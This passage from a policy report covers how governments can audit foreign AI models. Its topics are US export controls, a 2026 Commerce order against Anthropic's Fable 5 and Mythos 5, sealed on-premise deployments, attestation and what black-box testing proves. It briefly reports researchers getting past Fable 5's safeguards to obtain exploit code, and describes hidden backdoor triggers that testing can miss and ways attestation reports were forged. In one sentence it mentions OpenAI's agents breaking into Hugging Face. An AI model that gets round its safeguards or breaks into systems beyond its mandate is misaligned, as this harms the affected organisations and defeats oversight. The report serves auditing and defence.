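- An export sends the item out of the United States.
- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to a new user, or puts it to a new use, within one foreign country.
- A deemed export releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's home country. Letting the person read a document on a screen is enough, and so is explaining it aloud.

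Suppose a Dutch police force uses an American company's language model to summarise witness statements. The model runs on the company's servers. The force's auditor wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, so she asks for its weights and the document that describes its training.

| What happens | What the law calls it |
|---|---|
| An officer in Rotterdam sends the model a witness statement and gets a summary | Traditionally, not an export |
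| The company sends the weights to the auditor in The Hague | Export |
| The auditor flies to California and reads the training document there | Deemed export |
| The auditor passes the weights to a laboratory in Delft | In-country transfer |
| The auditor sends them to a specialist in Brussels | Re-export |

An officer who uses a model remotely needs no licence because she receives only its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. An auditor who receives the model's weights or documents would have the means to run it or build a similar one. Whether he needs a licence depends on whether the United States controls those weights or documents, and for which countries. Export law therefore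 tends to restrict the access needed for deeper inspection but not black-box testing.

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications alongside Commerce, and the process can take up to 90 days. A buyer can avoid some of the delay by requiring the supplier to obtain, before the contract is signed, a licence that names the inspectors and covers later versions of the model. JSP 936 directs British teams to assess foreign controls on data and models, so teams that follow it should at least notice the problem. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the American rules do not cover technology that its maker has published.

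### Military technical data

The State Department runs a stricter system for weapons and other military products, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list of products it controls includes some command and intelligence systems. A company needs approval to share technical data about a listed product with almost any foreigner, including officials of allied governments. Technical data is the information needed to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify the product, which is much of what an auditor would ask for. Letting a foreigner inspect the product also counts as releasing technical data if the inspection reveals such data.

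Explaining a model to foreign auditors can also need approval. An American engineer who tells Polish inspectors why a listed target detector fails in snow may be providing a "defence service", which requires an agreement approved by the State Department.

The two systems also treat nationality differently. If a Polish inspector used to be a citizen of Belarus, showing her controlled technology in the United States is an export to Poland under the Commerce rules, because only her latest citizenship or permanent residence matters. Under ITAR, it is an export to every country whose citizenship she holds or has held. Belarus is under an American arms embargo, so the Polish army would have to leave her off the team unless an exemption applies.

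Since September 2024, approved companies and government bodies in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many ITAR items without individual licences. Poland and Germany have no such exemption. There appears to be no public information on whether Saturn, the Polish army's new targeting system, falls under ITAR.

### American control of model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, the first American rule to single out model weights. It mostly rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful proprietary models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An exception let companies send such weights to organisations based in the United States or in 18 allied countries, among them Britain, Germany and Japan. Poland was not one of the 18, so an American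 laboratory would have needed a licence to install its largest model in a Polish ministry, and BIS would normally have refused.

The main duties under the AI Diffusion Rule were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

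The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and its main provisions concern chips and data centres rather than model weights. It controls advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented it as closing a loophole in the existing limits on chip shipments. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A police force in Singapore that wanted to run a large American model in its own buildings might therefore need a licence for the computers but not for the weights.

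There is currently no general licence requirement for model weights. Restrictions on particular countries, buyers and uses remain, and BIS can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations.

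On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring an individual licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, and threatening criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order applied equally to a ministry in London and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices in California. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

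Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Mayer Brown says BIS appeared to treat the model itself as a controlled item, and that it counted remote use as a release. On that view, the officer in Rotterdam would need a licence as well.

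On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reinstate the requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised American evaluators early access to its most capable models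 and their safeguards, and staff to help them.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By November Anthropic was offering the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to security teams and life scientists who passed its vetting.

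### Why the government acted, and what critics said

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official said that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

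Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. When it repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Two members of Congress from each party asked Commerce whether other models had the same ability, and whether it had followed the statute's process for consulting other departments and the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

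At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that "is informed" letters did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not share it with the government before release. Such sharing is officially voluntary.

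Some critics suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is little evidence for this beyond the timing. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues more broadly that volatile American control undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

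### Audits that depend on continued access

For a foreign government, how quickly it lost access to Fable 5 matters more than the argument over how dangerous the model was. AISI had helped test the safeguards, but three days after the launch no British official could lawfully use the model. The order made no exception for allies. Britain asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which relied on an unnamed source.

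The restored product also differed from the one testers had examined. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign buyer who had measured Fable's accuracy in its first three days would have had to repeat the test and record which model gave each answer. American government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards.

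A foreign tester can lose access without any export order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although similar American bodies had tested it. No licence requirement was in force by then, so this appears to have been the company's decision. It is not clear whether American officials influenced it.

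A copy of the model on the buyer's own machines would have kept running in June. But an order on the same terms would have stopped the supplier from sending the next version and required a licence even to pass the copy to another ministry in the same country. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible because a company cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid, though a government can also break its guarantee in an emergency.

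### The British committee's response

The UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the order ended. The government's policy was that Britain could have enough control over a technology without owning all of it, partly through alliances and partnerships. The committee thought the order had exposed shortcomings in this approach. It wanted the government to ensure that no foreign government could cut off key technologies on a "whim", according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*.

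The committee asked ministers to define what they mean by technological sovereignty, to identify the foreign technologies that Britain depends on, and to use this analysis when deciding what to buy. Ministers had refused to list the capabilities they want to keep in British hands, citing national security. The committee answered that withholding the list probably hid nothing from Russia or China and left British companies uninformed. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told the House of Commons on 9 July that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026)).

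She was right about models that run on the supplier's servers. The committee did not propose that Britain build everything itself, and its remedies, such as investment funds and government contracts for British firms, would take years to produce a rival to the leading American models. Even computers on British soil could depend on decisions made abroad, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

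### Russian code reviews and the American disclosure law

A supplier's government may also worry about what foreign inspectors learn. For years, companies selling security software to Russian state bodies needed a certificate from FSTEC, an agency under the defence ministry, or from the FSB security service. To get one, they could have to let inspectors search their source code for hidden functions. Reuters reported in 2017 that FSTEC had reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the next three years. Cisco, IBM and SAP had allowed reviews, but Symantec had stopped because it doubted that one of the laboratories involved was independent enough of the Russian state.

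The most contentious review was of ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise program that alerts security staff to suspicious network activity. The Pentagon relied on it. In 2016 Echelon, a Russian company with military ties, examined the source code for FSTEC. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said such reviews took place on premises it controlled outside Russia and that no code left those premises. Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report any weaknesses to the Russian government, but only after telling the software's maker and getting its permission.

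Reuters found no case in which hackers had used information from a review. The concern was still reasonable, because an inspector who remembered a weakness could have used it against other customers, including the Pentagon.

Congress responded in August 2018 with section 1655 of the annual defence act. (The same act contains the export control statute that Lutnick used in 2026.) Section 1655 bars the Pentagon from using newly bought information technology, cyber security products or weapons systems unless the supplier discloses certain reviews by foreign governments since 2013. Suppliers must report any foreign government's review of code written specially for the Pentagon and, for other products the Pentagon uses, reviews by governments it has listed as cyber threats. They must also disclose any obligation to allow such reviews in future. The law does not prohibit reviews, but if the Pentagon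 sees a risk in one, it must act to reduce the risk, for example by attaching conditions to the purchase.

The section remains law, but its ban operates through procurement regulations, which the Pentagon published in draft only in November 2024. The section therefore had little practical effect for at least its first six years. Russia has barred its state bodies from using foreign software in important parts of critical infrastructure since January 2025.

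Once final regulations apply, the law could make American suppliers more cautious with allies too. A company that let Polish inspectors read code it had written for the Pentagon would have to report this, but it would not have to report showing them an ordinary commercial product unless Poland were on the list. The statute refers to "code" and, as in trade agreements, it is unclear whether that includes model weights.

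### Orders to hand over data

Inspecting a model does not protect data its supplier already holds. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. Investigators need a judge's warrant for the content of messages, and in some cases a company can ask the court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law.

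Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as amended in 2024, gives the intelligence agencies a broader power to direct companies to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target, and the companies normally have to keep their involvement secret. A foreign defence ministry is an obvious target.

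In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said it had not happened so far.

A supplier can give its home government only the data it can reach. Michael Waidner of the Fraunhofer institute dismissed the issue on these grounds for police who run Gotham on an isolated network. Anthropic, however, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, so a ministry using the model through the company's service would leave a month of its requests with an American firm. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated monitoring would run on records stored in the customer's own systems. An auditor would then need to check whether the monitoring software sends any of those records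 back to Anthropic.

### China's controls on algorithms

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added several AI technologies to those requiring a licence. They included speech synthesis and systems that analyse data to recommend content to individual users. ByteDance then needed Chinese government approval to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm. When an American-led venture took over the US business in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to it and kept ownership.

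A Chinese company with a technology in the licensed group must get permission before it holds substantive talks with a foreign customer, and it applies for the licence itself after signing the contract. If the catalogue covers a supplier's model, the supplier could therefore break Chinese law by negotiating detailed audit terms before it has that permission.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items and related technical documents. It applies when Chinese companies or citizens provide these to foreigners, even if nothing crosses a border, much as the American rule on deemed exports does. If Serbia's data protection commissioner had asked Huawei for the face recognition model behind Belgrade's cameras, the company might have needed Beijing's permission, depending on how officials classified the model. A 2017 law also obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to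 support the state's intelligence work.

These controls matter less for a model whose weights are already public. The Chinese government cannot recall the weights of DeepSeek's R1, for example. But DeepSeek might need a licence to let a foreign ministry check the training data for signs of a planted backdoor.

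## What a government can see when the model runs on its own machines

A foreign government can order a supplier to stop an online service, but it has much less control over a copy of the model already installed on the buyer's machines. The buyer can also test an installed copy in private and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The buyer cannot always see the weights, though, because a supplier can now install a model in a ministry's building without letting anyone who works there read its weights.

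### Five arrangements

Governments use foreign models in roughly five ways. Officials can send requests to the supplier's online service, which keeps the model on the supplier's computers. A national cloud runs the model in data centres inside the buyer's country. A sealed on-premise deployment runs it on the buyer's own machines but encrypts it so the buyer can't read it. A supplier that licenses its weights gives the buyer a readable copy under a contract. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and the buyer downloads them.

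The table shows what each arrangement normally allows, although a contract can change some of the answers.

| Can the buyer... | Online service | National cloud | Sealed on-premise | Licensed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| see its own logs? | Its own requests and answers, and whatever the supplier shares | Usually, through the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| freeze a version? | Only until the supplier retires it | If the contract allows it | Yes, while the licence and keys last | Yes, while the licence lasts | Yes |
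| test without the supplier watching? | No | Only if the supplier has no part in running it | Yes, if no data flows back | Yes | Yes |
| read the weights? | No | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |
| see the training data? | No | No | No | Only if the contract adds it | Rarely |
| keep running if cut off? | No | Depends on who holds the weights and keys | Until it needs a new key or licence | Yes, without new versions | Yes, without new versions |

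What a government can see on a national cloud varies because the term covers very different set-ups. An American company may run the data centre with its own staff, or a state-owned operator may run everything and receive only updates. The Oxford Martin School reports that Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers who gave evidence to the British Parliament, said control of the infrastructure matters more than its location. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index of national AI programmes which concludes that building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

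Private testing keeps the test questions from the supplier, which could otherwise train its next version on them and inflate later results. It also lets an intelligence service check how well a model handles the service's real material, which cannot be sent abroad for testing.

Testing is also cheaper on the buyer's own machines. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a flat per-server licence for Google's Gemini models, with no per-use charges or usage tracking. A police force with such a licence could run a million test cases for little more than the cost of the electricity.

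Governments usually don't get access to training data under any of the five arrangements. Apertus is one of the few exceptions. Swiss public universities released it in September 2025 with its weights and the means to reconstruct its training data. It is much weaker than the leading proprietary models.

### How a supplier seals a model

NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run most large AI models, sells technology for sealing models off from the operators of the machines they run on. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, organisations that wanted AI on their own premises often had to build a model or use an open one, because owners of proprietary models could not trust the operators not to copy the weights.

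Sealing relies on confidential computing, which means hardware that runs a program while keeping its contents unreadable to the machine's owner. It also relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which software it is running. Suppose an interior ministry wants a sealed language model to summarise intercepted messages. The installation works like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights with a key that it keeps. It delivers the encrypted file together with the program that will run the model.
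2. The ministry's server starts the program in a protected area of memory, which the processor encrypts. An administrator can see that the program is running, but would get only scrambled data by copying its memory. The graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic also shut the administrator out.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A fingerprint is a short number computed from every byte of a file, so that changing any byte gives a different number.
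4. The hardware signs the fingerprints. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do this with a secret key that the company builds into each chip in the factory and that no software can read, according to NVIDIA.
5. A checking service confirms the signatures and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
6. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected area.
7. The program decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests.

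Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the key moves only after mutual attestation, where each side verifies the other.

The ministry decides which documents go in, where the answers go and how long to keep the logs. According to NVIDIA, the supplier sees neither the inputs nor the outputs. The ministry, in turn, never sees the weights, so an inspector has only black-box access, but can test the model in private and run as many tests as the machines can handle.

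Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the errors of NEC's face recognition for different groups without the model's weights, training data or decision logic. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge therefore goes too far in arguing that governments cannot assess bias or accuracy without them. Its argument applies better to hidden behaviour, which an inspector without access to the weights can find only if a test happens to trigger it.

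A ministry could in principle run white-box experiments without holding the weights. The auditors and the supplier would agree on a program that runs the experiments inside the protected area and releases only the results, and attestation would show both sides that this program had run. *Attestable Audits*, a paper in the reading list of RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, develops this idea for standard tests of AI models. The method suits routine tests better than a search for a backdoor, because the auditors would have to specify each experiment in advance and could not easily follow up an odd result. The supplier would also have to check that the results did not reveal the weights.

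### Weaknesses of the protection

Attestation proves that the approved program is running, but that program may be harmful. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against a malicious software package from the supplier, faulty code inside the protected area or a program that records users' requests. The interior ministry can see less of what the supplier's program does than it could on an ordinary server, where administrators can watch a program's activity in memory.

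To address this, the ministry can keep the machine off outside networks, the protection the Bavarian police rely on for Gotham. It can also demand the source code of the program that runs the model, even if the weights stay secret, and check that the approved package matches what that code produces (binary equivalence). NVIDIA accepts that the most sensitive deployments may still need source code review, outside audits or evidence that others can reproduce the build.

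The hardware has weaknesses too. Some attacks use side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. The *Security Model* from Cohere, a Canadian maker of language models, lists side channels and deep physical access to the chips among the risks the company cannot fully remove. In autumn 2025, university researchers in Europe and the United States defeated the protections in Intel and AMD server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. One group extracted keys that sign attestation reports and could then forge reports that looked genuine. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these protections to withstand attackers with physical access.

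Who bears this risk depends on where the machine is. In a sealed on-premise deployment, the buyer's staff have physical access, so the supplier risks a capable state laboratory extracting the weights. The supplier may insist on guarded rooms or keep its best model out of the country. With an online service, the supplier has physical access, so the buyer risks receiving forged reports. In a national cloud, who bears the risk depends on who runs the building.

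Both sides also depend on the chip makers. In NVIDIA's design, the checking service can pass the evidence to services run by NVIDIA or Intel. A Dutch ministry that checks an American model this way relies on two more American companies. An air-gapped site cannot reach those services, so it needs its own checking service and up-to-date copies of the approved fingerprints.

The key service matters most if relations with the supplier's country break down. A sealed model keeps its readable weights only in protected memory, and *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the model vanishes when someone cuts the power. The machine then needs the key to start again. If the key service is in the ministry's building and holds a key that does not expire, the ministry can restart the model itself. If the supplier runs the key service, an order like that of June 2026 could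 prevent the model from restarting.

This distinction matters for Poland's Saturn system. The defence ministry says that only the army owns the encryption keys, but a sealed system has keys for the buyer's data and a separate key for the supplier's model. It is not public whether any of Saturn's models are sealed this way, or who would hold the model key.

### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

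A government that tests a model in March needs to know that the same model is still answering in September. With readable weights, this is fairly easy. The inspectors compute a fingerprint of the weights on the day of the test and compare it with a new one each time the model starts. A common method, SHA-256, produces a number of 256 binary digits. Two different files would match by accident with a probability of about

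1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 / 10⁷⁷

The inspectors should also record the system instructions, the program, its settings and any tools connected to the model.

Sealed weights complicate this because attestation normally covers the software that loads when the protected area starts, and the program opens the weights file later. If the program accepts any file that its key can decrypt, the signed report looks the same whether the program has loaded March's weights or September's. The supplier can fix this by writing the fingerprint of the approved weights into the program and having it reject all others. The signed report then covers both the program and the weights. A buyer should ask whether the supplier has done this, since a system can support attestation without it.

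Every update breaks some part of the proof. How much testing the inspectors need to repeat depends on what changed:

| Update | Fingerprint that changes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the operating system | Program | Rerun a sample of old tests and compare the answers |
| New system instructions | Instructions | Rerun tests of behaviour, including refusals |
| Compressed copy of the same model, to save memory | Weights | Rerun all tests, since compression can change rare answers |
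| New model version | Weights, often the program too | Start again |

A fingerprint shows that a model has changed, but not how much. Altering the last digit of one weight changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the whole model. A buyer with readable weights can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see which changed, but not what the change does. A buyer with a sealed model has only the supplier's description of the update.

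Sealing also makes patching harder. Fortanix, which sells key services for such systems, says the keys stay locked if the software differs even slightly from the approved configuration. This protects the ministry against secret changes, but it also prevents the ministry from fixing a security hole without the supplier's approval. If the supplier alone controls the approved list, it can approve an update that the ministry has never tested. The ministry should therefore keep its own list of tested fingerprints and send no requests to a machine that reports any other fingerprint.

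Attestation can also help buyers of online services, because the software that sends a request can require a signed report before it releases any data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on tools for making data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out the design and its security risks. Cohere says its service detects substituted code and refuses the connection. Buyers can rely on such assurances only as far as outsiders can check the evidence for them. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the security and privacy assurances of Private AI Compute, Google's equivalent, as difficult to verify.

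Cryptography could replace trust in the chips, but it is slow. With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, notes that this makes a model several orders of magnitude slower. If it were a thousand times slower, an answer that now takes two seconds would take over half an hour. Computing directly on encrypted data is also slow. *OpenPcc* cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, so a 300-token reply would take 25 minutes.

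### What defence and intelligence buyers have received

Google has sold Gemini to run in customers' own data centres since August 2025. Buyers get audit logs and detailed access controls, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The product, Google Distributed Cloud, comes in connected and air-gapped versions and ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks, according to Google Cloud. It offers "zero-touch" updates, which are convenient for companies but make inspection harder because an inspector would have to test each one. At an air-gapped site, someone has to bring updates in, so the buyer has a chance to check them before they are installed.

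Several security bodies outside the United States have bought Google systems that can run on their own premises. Google named two Singaporean agencies among the early customers for Gemini in this form. They are the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which belongs to the defence ministry, and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other home security services. In May 2025 the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, ordered two isolated copies of Google's air-gapped cloud as a general software platform, not specifically for AI. NATO's communications agency signed a contract for the air-gapped cloud in November 2025 to support an analysis and training centre in the Polish city of Bydgoszcz.

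These buyers can keep their data away from Google and test Gemini as often as they like, but Google has not announced that any of them can read the model's weights.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services that the US Defense Department has approved at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to secret. The approval shows that the platform met requirements for protecting such information, but it does not establish how accurately Gemini reads a satellite image or whether the model has a backdoor.

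In April 2026 the American cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single air-gapped server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the customer or Cirrascale owns the hardware, that it is "completely outside of Google", and that it runs the full model, not a reduced version. This arrangement doesn't give the customer access to the weights, because Google's model stays sealed on the server.

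American agencies can get more from a product that uses open models. On 30 June 2026, Palantir introduced a system that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in air-gapped government installations. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. An agency with those weights could run white-box tests on the model before and after training it.

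In March 2025, Singapore's defence technology agencies chose an option between sealed and open models by agreeing with the French company Mistral to adapt its models for the armed forces. It is not public whether Singapore holds a readable copy of every model it uses.

### The case for running foreign models at home

Starting from the American order of June 2026, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that almost no country can keep up with the leading AI laboratories, since a single training run may soon cost more than a billion dollars. They say most countries can instead afford to run other people's models on computers they control. Their indicative estimate is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the machines needed for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, plus tens of millions a year for independent testing and staff training.

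They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce leading models, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Security-critical users should regularly practise switching to the reserve. If suppliers suddenly withdrew their models, a government would then still have AI, though of lower quality.

Their paper deals mainly with keeping AI available, but the advice would also help inspectors. A country with the machines and staff to run models itself can freeze a version and test it without the supplier watching. The advice has a drawback that the paper hardly discusses. A ministry with two main models and a reserve has to run three sets of tests and repeat each one whenever that model is updated. If testing capacity is scarce, the ministry may know less about each of the three models than it would have known about one.

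Woodward and Rogoyski have several doubts about relying on open weights:

- The reserve may be weaker. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 41 tests of attacking real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, taking control of the target program, while the best proprietary models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the proprietary models' safeguards, so a paying customer would not have had all of that ability.
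- The reserve may need more machines than a ministry has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run them.
- The reserve has risks of its own. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its origins may be unclear.
- Governments may restrict open models too. China could keep later versions at home, and the United States has reportedly considered limiting the use of Chinese open models.

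The last possibility, that Washington might press its allies to adopt the same limits, is the main concern in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). One foreign government would then control both the models a country normally uses and those it keeps in reserve. The paper therefore recommends storing the weights locally, with enough machines to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service.

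Storing a model on its own machines largely solves a government's problem of access. But without the makers' training data, this does little to show whether an open model contains a backdoor. For a European army, a Chinese model's origins may be a stronger objection than its lower scores.

*The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, from informationmatters, reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders turned to an open-weight model because the American models would not help. This supports the idea of a reserve, but the model they trusted was Chinese. It is only one case, and Hugging Face has more technical skill than a typical police force.

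Many tasks do not need a leading model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries separate uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that require the best. Translating routine reports probably belongs in the first group, and finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software in the second. For the first group, the doubts about weaker models matter little, and being able to inspect a model's weights may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

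### Britain's open-weight contract

The British government has started to build such a capacity. On 2 December 2026 it announced a £2 million contract with Doubleword, a company founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford. Over 18 months, Doubleword is to give the government access to "leading open-weight AI models" running on British infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

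The machines and their operator will be British, but the models may be foreign. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* lists the company's own Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, among the models Doubleword already runs. If the government chooses this model, American officials could not switch off the copy in Britain, and British inspectors could examine its weights. They could also examine much of the data used to train the Nemotron models, which NVIDIA has published and most makers of open-weight models have not. Inspectors could not do this with a Chinese model whose maker keeps its data secret.

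The contract is small compared with the Surrey estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for national computing capacity, although the government is also spending much larger sums on supercomputers. The government presented the contract as a way to strengthen national control and save money. Having the weights on British machines would allow a thorough inspection, but the government would still have to assign someone to do it and provide the staff.

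The second contract announced that day, worth £3.1 million, went to the defence company Arondite. The contract will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. This would make it easier to act on a bad test result, because the forces could drop a faulty model without losing the whole system. But models could also change faster than inspectors can test them, so the Ministry of Defence would need to test each replacement before anyone has to use it.

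## What governments learn by testing foreign models from outside

The British forces will have to test each model they swap in, usually without its training data and often without its weights. Government laboratories have published tests of this kind for years, first of face recognition and more recently of language models. These tests measure accuracy, bias and resistance to misuse well. Simple arithmetic shows how far a good result can be trusted.

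### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the Polish army tries a tank detector on 10,000 drone images and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspectors want the largest p that still fits what they saw reasonably well, so they set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, which gives the 3/n rule of thumb:

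p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. That is a good result, but if the army runs 200,000 images a day through the detector, it could still make up to 60 mistakes a day. A single failure in the test would have raised the limit to about 0.047%.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 images are video frames from 50 flights, many show nearly the same scene. They may then provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, which would put the limit at 6%. The limit also applies only to the mix of images the inspectors used. If 300 of them show snow, the limit for snow is 1%, and if none do, the test gives no limit for snow.

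The limit does not cover a deliberate trigger, because the formula assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the detector will see in use. An enemy who knows the trigger chooses what the detector sees.

### Face recognition

Face recognition suits testing from outside because the testers know whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long run a test in which developers from any country submit compiled software and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap for Asian faces, which suggested that the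 training data mattered, although NIST had not seen any of it.

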